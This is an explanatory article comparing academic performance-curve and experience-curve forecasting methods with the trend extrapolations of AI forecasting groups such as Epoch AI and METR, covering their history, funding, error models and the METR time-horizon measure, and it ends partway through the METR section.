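# AI forecasting groups and academic research on technology forecasting

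## The two research communities and where they came from

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict how well a technology will perform, what it will cost and how far it will spread. Governments and firms use these forecasts to decide which research to fund and when to replace old equipment. University researchers have worked on the problem for most of a century, and they publish mainly in journals such as *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* and *Research Policy*. Academic technology forecasting has covered aircraft, solar panels, computer memory and many other technologies.

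A newer community of researchers studies a single technology, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them work in small nonprofits outside universities or loosely attached to them. The best-known AI forecasting groups are AI Impacts, Epoch AI, METR, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. Between them they estimate the computing power that goes into AI models, measure what the models can do, ask experts when they expect AI to reach particular milestones, and write scenarios. Researchers in both communities spend much of their time fitting trend lines to data on past progress and extending them, so they share a few terms.

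### Four basic terms

A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by their ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. If a computer performs 1,000 operations per second, its successor five years later performs 10,000, and the next, after another five years, performs 100,000, the three points form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. On an ordinary chart, the first two would be near the bottom. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods.

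The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Over a time t, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, it grows by a factor of 4 in one year and 16 in two. If the doubling time is four months instead, the two-year factor is 64, so a modest error in the doubling time causes a large error in the forecast.

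A performance curve records how a technology's cost or performance changes over time or with production. If a battery costs $100 per unit of storage and the price falls by 10% a year, the curve runs $100, $90, $81, $73 and reaches about $35 after ten years. The generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that the yearly percentage change stays roughly constant. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noticed that the number of components on a computer chip doubled regularly.

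An experience curve predicts a product's cost from cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, rather than from the date. The hypothesis, also known as Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles. If the fall is 20% and a product costs $100 when makers have produced 1,000 units, it will cost $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. The cost after x units is proportional to x^(−b), and a b of about 0.32 gives the 20% fall. Each doubling takes twice as many new units as the one before, so costs fall more and more slowly unless output keeps rising.

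The experience curve and a pure time trend are hard to tell apart when output grows steadily. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20% fall per doubling looks exactly like a fall of about 10.6% a year. The difference still matters a great deal for policy. If the experience curve holds, a government can lower the price by buying more of the product, whereas under a pure time trend it could just as well wait.

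### Academic technology forecasting

The experience curve came from aircraft manufacturing. In "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" (1936), the American aeronautical engineer Theodore P. Wright reported that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about a fifth with every doubling of the number built. Economists later took up the idea, most famously Kenneth Arrow in his 1962 paper on learning by doing.

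Forecasting as a profession developed elsewhere, around military and government planning. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the armed forces, proposed the Delphi method, which collects the views of a panel of experts by questionnaire. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), its first purpose was to forecast the effect of technology on warfare. By the late 1960s the field had manuals, including Erich Jantsch's *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries, and Robert Ayres's *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). The journal that is now *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* also began in 1969. As Ayres's title implies, the typical reader was a planner with a research budget.

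The resulting field is broad and rather loose, covering expert panels, scenarios, patent analysis and many kinds of curves. Tsai and colleagues note that no method is generally accepted as the best, because the choice depends on the available data and experts and on the user's needs. They searched two databases for work from 1990 to 2022 and found 5,498 items, many only loosely relevant. They kept 25 studies that used quantitative trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past data and extends it forward. The performance-curve researchers, whose work is closest to that of the AI groups, are one group within this much larger field.

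Three places have led that family since 2000. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Christopher Magee and Heebyung Koh published long performance records for information technology in 2006 and for energy technology in 2008. Their "functional approach" tracks a function, such as storing information, through every generation of device that performs it, so the record continues when one device replaces another. Magee and Jeffrey Funk later wrote about technologies that improved rapidly before commercial production, which is hard to explain with the experience curve. In 2020 Magee, Giorgio Triulzi and Jeff Alstott estimated rates of improvement from patent data.

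The second place is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, an independent centre for the study of complex systems. There Béla Nagy, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik compared rival formulas for technological progress using a large collection of cost records, in a 2013 paper. Farmer moved to Oxford, where he and François Lafond continued this line of research at the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Their 2016 paper, "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?", added measured error ranges to forecasts of this kind. Lafond's chapter *Forecasting Technological Progress*, published by the Santa Fe Institute's press, brings together a decade of the Oxford work.

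### The AI forecasting groups

The five groups differ a good deal in age, size and purpose. The dates and funders below come from the groups' own pages, except for the AI Futures Project's founding date, which comes from Wikipedia, and some details of the Forecasting Research Institute's funding, which come from its funder. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

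| Group | Start | Main product | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Surveys of AI researchers; studies of past technological change | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, private donors |
| Epoch AI | April 2022, after a volunteer project of 2021 | Databases on AI models, chips and data centres; tests of AI models | Coefficient Giving |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 (public launch) | Forecasting tournaments and expert panels | Coefficient Giving |
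| METR | 2023, as a separate organisation | Time horizons; risk assessments of AI models | The Audacious Project and many other donors |
| AI Futures Project | October 2024 | The scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*; a forecasting model | Survival and Flourishing Fund, one major individual donor |

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts as an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. According to AI Impacts, they turned to AI when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented its risks. The group considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It has estimated how much hardware would match a human brain, traced hardware trends and looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It has always been small. As of July 2022, it had received a little over $700,000 in total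 from its three main funders, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. Grace is now the only researcher on its staff list, which also includes eighteen past contributors. The latest posts on its blog are about its survey of AI researchers.

Epoch AI grew much larger. According to its *Making sense of AI*, the founders were volunteers who began collecting data on hundreds of machine learning models in 2021 because they thought the industry ran on "hype and vibes". Their 2022 paper on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, made the group well known. Open Philanthropy then gave it a first grant of $1.96 million. The donations with stated amounts on Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50 million. Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* for November 2026 include estimates of what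 Anthropic spends on computing, a count of chip shipments, and a trial of six AI models on the staff's own work tasks.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. METR's *Updates* date the announcement of the split to September 2023 and the new name to December. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large grant, about $17 million. The grant was part of some $38 million for a joint project on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities with RAND, where the Delphi method was developed. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its best-known product is a chart of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a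 skilled human. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

Of the AI forecasting groups, the Forecasting Research Institute is the least specific to AI. Its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is known for research on who predicts political events accurately, and its mission at launch was to advance the science of forecasting in general, according to *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute* (McCaslin 2022). In its first project, a tournament, more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century. AI has since become a large part of its work. Its standing AI panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate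 predictions, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Open Philanthropy funded this work through two programmes. Its forecasting programme gave the Forecasting Research Institute $10.08 million over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, 2025), and its programme on risks from advanced AI gave $1.07 million for the AI panel. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* carried a notice that the funder was winding down its Forecasting Fund.

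The AI Futures Project is the youngest of the five, founded in October 2024 according to its Wikipedia article. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs it. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described very rapid progress towards AI that matches and then exceeds general human abilities. *AI 2040* is a scenario the group recommends. On the group's donation page, the staff describe it as a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

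These groups are closely connected. Christiano went from AI Impacts to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Kokotajlo and McCaslin are past contributors to AI Impacts. Epoch AI built a software engineering test for METR in 2025, and METR and the AI Futures Project have offices one floor apart in Berkeley. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has given money to Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project, and METR has received money on its recommendation. Agreement among these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

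### What each side wants from a forecast

Energy policy has shaped much of the academic work on performance curves. Whether a country can afford to give up fossil fuels depends on the future cost of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, so officials need cost estimates for each, with realistic error ranges, decades ahead. Rupert Way, Farmer and two colleagues applied their methods to this problem in 2022, in "Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition". An earlier paper by Way, Farmer, Lafond and others treated technologies as assets in an investment portfolio. Lafond, Farmer and Diana Greenwald studied American war production in the 1940s to find out whether a surge in demand lowers costs, which a government needs to know when it considers a subsidy. These researchers want a rule that holds across many technologies and have no special stake in any one of them.

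Most of the AI groups started out of concern about advanced AI. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and its staff argue that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings" because events could move too fast for a response once the danger is obvious. AI Impacts studies how much warning people would get before disruptive change. The AI Futures Project aims to influence policy as well as make forecasts. For these purposes, what an AI model can do matters more than what it costs, and a forecast that arrives a year late may be useless.

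Epoch AI is a partial exception. Its staff wrote in their *2022 impact report* that they were forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI with very large economic effects, to help with its governance. They now call the organisation neutral on whether AI progress is good and make no policy recommendations. The change shows in the group's finances. It does contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no funding from them, and it declines donations from employees of the leading AI developers.

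Because their aims differ, the two communities also work with different data. A researcher studying solar panels starts with prices, which buyers and sellers have recorded for decades, and can test the same formula on dozens of other products. An AI group has one technology with a short history, and nobody routinely records what AI models can do. Before METR could plot any results, it had to hire software developers to do its test tasks by hand and record how long they took.

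## How academics forecast with performance and experience curves

For decades, forecasters who extended a cost curve usually gave a single predicted cost with no error range. Between 2013 and 2018, the researchers at Santa Fe and Oxford measured how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They gathered cost records for dozens of products, made forecasts from past dates using only the data available before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

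### The two laws with random shocks

Natural logarithms simplify the calculations, because a constant percentage change becomes a constant step. A step of −0.10 in the natural logarithm of a cost is a fall of about 10%, and a step of 0.69 is a doubling. Let y(t) stand for the logarithm of a product's unit cost in year t, after removing inflation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the generalised Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

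y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

This year's log cost equals last year's plus the drift μ, which is the average yearly change, plus a random shock n(t). The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The price therefore falls by about 10% in an average year, but a fall of 20% or a slight rise would not be unusual.

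In this model the shocks add up. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels by 20% in one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and nothing in the model returns the price to its old path.

Wright's law has the same form, with cumulative production in place of time. If x(t) is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

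where η(t) is again a random shock. The exponent ω is the experience curve's −b, so it is negative when experience goes with lower costs.

If cumulative production grows at a constant log rate r, the bracket equals r every year and the equation becomes Moore's law with a drift of μ = ωr. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found that it holds closely in real data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). In their solar data, log cost changed by an average of −0.121 a year and log cumulative production by 0.318. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.38, the same exponent they got by estimating Wright's law directly.

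Booms and slumps in production do little to help distinguish the two laws, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If production grows at an average log rate g and its yearly growth has a variance of σ², the growth of cumulative production has a variance of about σ² tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At g = 0.10 the multiplier is about 0.05, so the standard deviation of cumulative production's growth is less than a quarter of that of production's growth. For acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and fibres, the standard deviation of yearly growth is 0.178 for production and 0.025 for cumulative production.

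### The first large comparison

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 10 to 39 years of records for each of 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used whatever data they could find in articles, government reports and market research, as long as it covered both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years. They put the records in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which the two later Oxford papers also used.

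They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting method to past data as if the later data were unknown. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data before a chosen year, predicted costs in the following years, and recorded the errors. They then moved the chosen year forward by one and repeated the process. They measured errors in logarithms, so forecasting half the true cost counted as an error of the same size as forecasting double.

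Nagy and colleagues tried Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and a formula by Goddard, who attributed falling costs to annual production. They also tried two combined formulas, one using annual and cumulative production and the other, by the economist William Nordhaus, using time and cumulative production.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law a close second. The difference between them was of borderline statistical significance at long forecast distances. Goddard's formula did worse at short distances, so cumulative production must contain information that annual production lacks. But it did not do much worse, which Nagy and colleagues took as a sign that economies of scale matter too. They also warned that annual output rarely fell much in their data, so they could not test Goddard's idea properly.

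Nordhaus's formula, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast badly. Its errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They blamed overfitting, the tendency of a formula with more adjustable numbers to match chance variation in the data. When time and cumulative production rise together, it is hard to tell from a short record how much each contributed to the fall in cost.

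Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A forecaster would therefore gain more from knowing how erratic a product's costs are than from choosing between Moore's and Wright's formulas. Nagy and colleagues estimated how large an error to expect at each forecast horizon, but they did not attach probabilities to it. They forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents, and noted that the range was not a confidence limit.

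### How forecast errors grow

The random walk allows a forecaster to attach probabilities. Suppose that the shocks are independent of each other and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The forecaster stands at year t, looks ahead by a forecast distance of τ years, and uses the last m yearly changes. After τ more years, the log cost will be

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + (the sum of τ new shocks)

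The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as μ̂, the average of the last m changes. This average depends on only two data points, because the steps in between cancel: μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)]/m. The forecast is then y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the true value leaves the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ new shocks)

The variance of each part follows from standard rules. Each new shock has variance K², and variances of independent quantities add, so τ shocks have a variance of τK². An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m around the true drift. Multiplying that mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks cause the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and the total is

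variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift on limited data. It is smaller than the τ term at first, equals it when the forecast distance matches the length of the record (τ = m), and is larger beyond that.

In an invented example, K is 0.15 and the forecaster uses five yearly changes. The square root of the variance is one standard deviation in logarithms, and raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to that power converts it to a factor.

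| Forecast distance (τ) | New shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/m) | Standard deviation, in logarithms | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 0.82 | 2.3 |

If the product costs $100 now and the estimated drift is −0.10, the central forecast for ten years ahead is about $37. The one-standard-deviation range is about $16 to $84, and the true cost has about a two in three chance of falling within it. With twenty yearly changes instead of five, the ten-year factor drops from 2.3 to 1.8. More past data cannot bring it below 1.6, because future shocks remain.

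The invented case treats K as known, but in practice the forecaster must estimate it from the same few years. Five calm years would make the band too narrow. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability. The expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, also grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

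### Why a fitted line gives narrower bands

The more common method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs by regression and extend it. The model behind this method is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where e(t) is a fresh, independent disturbance each year. The disturbance lasts one year and then disappears. If silicon becomes scarce and solar panels cost 20% more than the line predicts, the next forecast returns to the line as if nothing had happened. A forecaster who uses this model does not have to allow for ten years of accumulated shocks when looking ten years ahead, only for one year's disturbance and some doubt about where the line runs.

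In a second invented case, twenty yearly points are scattered around a line with a standard deviation of 0.15. Ten years beyond the last point, the regression formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.19, a factor of 1.2. For a random walk with a K of 0.15 and the same number of points, the factor is 1.8.

If shocks persist, the regression's uncertainty band is too narrow. Neighbouring points then share most of their past shocks, so twenty of them contain much less information than twenty independent measurements.

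A random-walk forecast starts at the last observed cost, while a regression forecast starts on the fitted trend line. Nagy and colleagues used regression, and their solar forecast began with a sudden drop because recent prices had risen above that line.

The choice between a random walk and a fitted line depends on whether shocks to cost last, and most cost records are too short to show this for a single product. Farmer and Lafond instead compared how well the two models forecast. They report that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

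### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond published their paper in *Research Policy* in 2016. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was too weak or irregular to be statistically significant, among them crude oil, nuclear electricity and American corn. The remaining 53 included transistors, beer, polyethylene and DNA sequencing. This selection makes the hindcasts less realistic, because Farmer and Lafond judged significance on each full record, including the years that the hindcasts later treated as unknown. A real forecaster cannot know in advance which technologies will keep improving.

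Farmer and Lafond gave each hindcast only six years of data, which provide five yearly changes, and forecast up to twenty years ahead. Using so little data makes the forecasts less accurate, but it allowed them to make 6,391. They used the error formula to pool the results, dividing each error by the product's estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, these scaled errors follow the same distribution for transistors as for beer, at every forecast distance.

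Many of the forecasts overlap. For example, forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 share most of their data. Ordinary significance tests do not apply to overlapping forecasts, so Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same number of products and years, and ran the same hindcasts on each. They used the spread of the simulated results to judge how far the real results could stray by chance.

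The errors grew with forecast distance about as fast as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that one year's shock is related to the next. They replace the shock n(t) with v(t) + θv(t−1), where the v terms are independent. If θ is positive, part of one year's shock carries over, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another and the shocks are less likely to cancel out. For long forecast distances and long data records, this makes the variance larger by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

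With a θ of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual errors very well from three to twenty years ahead. At one and two years the predicted errors were visibly too small, but chance could explain the gap, though only just at one year. This θ gives a long-run factor of about 1.9. In the first invented case, it leaves the one-year factor at about 1.2 but raises the five-year factor from 1.6 to 1.8 and the ten-year factor from 2.3 to 2.9.

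The evidence for θ = 0.63 is weaker than the good match suggests. Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it reproduced the errors, so the overall size of the predicted errors was bound to be right. The match across twenty distances is stronger evidence, since a single value could easily have failed to fit them all. But when they estimated θ on the individual records, the weighted average was only 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. They doubt that one θ fits every technology and say they could not establish whether their model is correctly specified.

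Changes in the drift could also have made the errors larger. But Farmer and Lafond found that the errors shrank as they lengthened the window of past data to sixteen yearly changes. If products had often switched from fast to slow improvement, old data would have been misleading and a short window would have forecast best. They present no windows longer than sixteen because fewer than a third of the technologies had long enough records. There was some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than predicted more than eleven years ahead, though few records reach that far.

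Products that improve quickly also improve erratically. Across the 53 technologies, K rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, while the cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. At a K of 0.83, a typical shock in a single year multiplies or divides the cost by 2.3, as much as the error accumulated over ten years in the first invented case.

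### Does cumulative production improve the forecast?

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to experience curves in a 2018 paper in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They used 51 of the same 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing because they lacked production data for it and electric ranges because their production had not grown.

Cumulative production is harder to measure than cost because few records start with the first unit. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing production by assuming that output had always grown at its average recorded rate. If a factory made 100 units in the first recorded year and output grew by 10% a year, they would put earlier production at 100/0.10 = 1,000 units. The correction is very large for products whose output grows slowly, and it produces some strange exponents. For isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, the estimate implies that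 cost falls by about 69% with each doubling of cumulative production. The record covers nine years, but one doubling would take about thirty at the recorded growth rate.

The hindcasts used the same six-year windows. Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster knew future production exactly, which no real forecaster does. Even with this advantage, Wright's law outperformed Moore's law only slightly. Its lead was clearest at the longest forecast horizons, where there are few forecasts, and the researchers put little weight on it. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so products that were hard to forecast with one law were generally hard to forecast with the other.

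According to their mathematics, Wright's law should do better when production is erratic, because a forecaster estimates the exponent from how cost responds when cumulative production speeds up or slows down. If production always grows at the same rate, there is no such variation to learn from, and the expected errors of the two methods are identical. Cumulative production is smooth in most records, so the advantage is small.

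In an earlier study, published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2008, Stephan Alberth instead found the experience curve much more accurate than a time trend. He measured how far ahead forecasts looked in doublings of cumulative production, whereas Lafond and colleagues measured it in years. The later papers, which found the two methods nearly tied, also used more technologies and many more forecasts, so their result is better supported for forecasting the cost in a given year.

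### Solar panels, energy systems and patents

Both Oxford papers used solar panels as their main example. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price in 2030 from 33 yearly changes. At a drift of −0.10 a year, the natural logarithm of the price falls by 1.7 over 17 years, so the median forecast is about $0.15. With θ at 0.63, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 1.03. The 2013 price is about 1.65 standard deviations above the median, so the probability that the 2030 price will be no lower than the 2013 price is about 5%.

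The same calculation gives the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that costs a third as much as solar panels and never gets cheaper on average. The gap between the logarithms of the two prices is 1.10 and shrinks by 0.10 a year, so the chance that solar is cheaper reaches one half after about eleven years. If the competitor's price is more volatile, the chance stays closer to one half before and after that point, but the year it reaches one half doesn't change.

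Lafond and colleagues repeated the solar forecast with Wright's law, assuming that cumulative production would keep growing at its past log rate of about 0.32 a year. Their central forecast was almost the same as the original. Wright's law is useful for estimating how costs would change if production grew faster or slower than before, provided that higher production causes costs to fall.

In a 2022 paper, Way, Farmer and two colleagues forecast the cost of the whole energy system. They made probabilistic cost forecasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Each forecast depended on how much of the technology the world would build. They then compared the total cost of the energy system under three scenarios and found that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the present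 system, even before counting the damage from climate change. Much of the saving comes from building more of these technologies, which by Wright's law makes each unit cheaper.

Such a calculation takes future production from a scenario, but the Oxford researchers have since tried to forecast production itself. Many technologies spread along an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Tsai and colleagues found that growth curves remained among the popular methods of extrapolating trends. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, gathered records of 120 mature technologies to test whether they follow one common process. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), roughly equal to all the useful energy the world consumes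 today. They conclude that even the most ambitious scenarios from the main energy and climate bodies underestimate solar power, but their own 90% range is wide, from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours.

All these methods need a record of past costs or output, and a new technology may have neither. Magee's group at MIT used patents instead. A 2020 paper by Triulzi, Alstott and Magee in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* related technologies' known rates of improvement to the positions of their patents in the citation network. Technologies whose patents are near the centre of the network tend to improve faster. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee assigned nearly all American patents to technology domains and used this relationship to estimate a rate of improvement for each domain, including many without a performance record.

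One way to check a patent method is to apply it to a technology with a long independent record. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) compared a patent-based estimate of improvement in corn breeding with the rate observed in field tests. Most patent domains have no such comparison, so their estimates extend a pattern found in the measured technologies to a much larger number of unmeasured ones.

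### Does production lower cost?

The energy forecasts assume that producing more of a technology lowers its cost, which hindcasting cannot test. Wright's law can predict costs well even if production has no effect on them, because it gives the same forecasts as a time trend when production grows steadily. Nordhaus made this objection in "The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change" (*The Energy Journal*, 2014).

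Part of Nordhaus's argument follows from Sahal's arithmetic. Suppose outside advances in science lower the logarithm of a product's cost by 0.05 a year, and experience has no effect. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by 0.20 a year, a fitted experience curve will have an exponent of −0.05/0.20 = −0.25. That looks like a 16% saving for every doubling of production, though none of it comes from experience. If experience has some effect, the outside progress inflates the estimated exponent by the same amount. Nordhaus concluded that estimated learning rates are generally too high, and that policy models using them would favour whichever technologies have the most exaggerated rates.

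When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so falling costs can also raise production, even if production has no effect on costs. Economists call this reverse causality. Lafond and colleagues set it aside to keep their model simple, and wrote that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not.

A 2016 study by Magee and his colleagues gave further evidence against the simple view that experience causes costs to fall, along with the rapid improvement before commercial production that he and Funk described. The study used the yearly number of patents as a measure of experience. In fields where that number did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially, so they followed the time trend but not the experience curve.

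Even if producing more does lower costs, it could do so in several ways. Workers may learn, factories may grow, or firms may spend more on research because they expect to sell more. A government that buys solar panels benefits in all three cases. But if orders later collapsed, savings that came only from large factories would disappear, while knowledge might remain.

In "Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?" (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War to test whether rising production causes costs to fall. The American government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because of the war rather than in response to lower prices, so reverse causality should have been weak. Production also rose much more abruptly than in peacetime, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The researchers attributed the fall in costs in roughly equal parts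 to growing experience and to a time trend independent of experience.

This result partly supports both sides. Greater production did lower costs, so a pure time trend is wrong, at least for wartime goods. But an experience curve fitted in the usual way would have overstated the effect of production by about a factor of two, the kind of bias that Nordhaus described. If the same split applied to solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production would by itself cut the price by about 12%, rather than the 23% that Lafond and colleagues estimated from the whole record. The split may not apply to solar, because wartime factories had guaranteed buyers and worked under pressures that solar manufacturers do not face.

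## How AI forecasting groups extrapolate trends

AI forecasting groups mostly fit a straight line to the logarithms of past data and extend it. The two best-known examples are Epoch AI's trend line for training compute and METR's for time horizons. Farmer and Lafond tested this straight-line method on cost records and found it less accurate, on average, than a random walk.

### Training compute

Developers of the largest AI models rarely disclose how much compute they used, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. If a developer describes the model and its training data, Epoch AI's staff can count the operations directly. Otherwise they work from the hardware:

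training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. A hundred days is about 8.6 million seconds, so the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in total. For the newest commercial models, the number of chips may be an estimate based on news reports and company statements. A twofold error in one model's estimate has little effect on a trend in which compute has grown ten-thousandfold.

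Epoch AI lists a model in its database if, for example, it beat the best earlier result on a recognised test, is widely used, or is often cited by other researchers. The main trend covers far fewer models, only the language models that rank in the top five by training compute. In its 2022 paper, the group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. At that rate it grows about fivefold each year, which is a slope of 0.7 in base-10 logarithms.

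The growth rate of training compute depends on the period measured. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, compute would grow about 200,000-fold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at the current rate.

A fitted line also doesn't account for limits on supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If the computing power used by the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of 5 a year, their share of the world's chips will double every year. At that rate, if the largest run used 1% of the chips today, the largest run would need all of them in under seven years. Epoch AI expects the trends behind the growth in training runs to last through 2030, which is consistent with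 this calculation.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks, most of them in software. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the filename of a particular type of file from four options. Another 97 took from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research. A computer could score all of them.

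METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time. According to METR (2026), using the ordinary average would increase task lengths by about 25%, and counting failed attempts would increase them too.

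Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Longer tasks are harder for the models, and Kwa and colleagues described the decline with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t. The researchers choose h and β to fit one model's results. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

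For a model with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, the formula gives a 64% chance of success on a 30-minute task and 36% on a two-hour task. Solving for t when p is 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Some tasks are variations on one another, so a model that solves one is likely to solve the rest. The researchers weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of related tasks, to keep large families from dominating the fit. Four related tasks therefore count as much as two unrelated ones.

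### The line through the models

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the date. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. They estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

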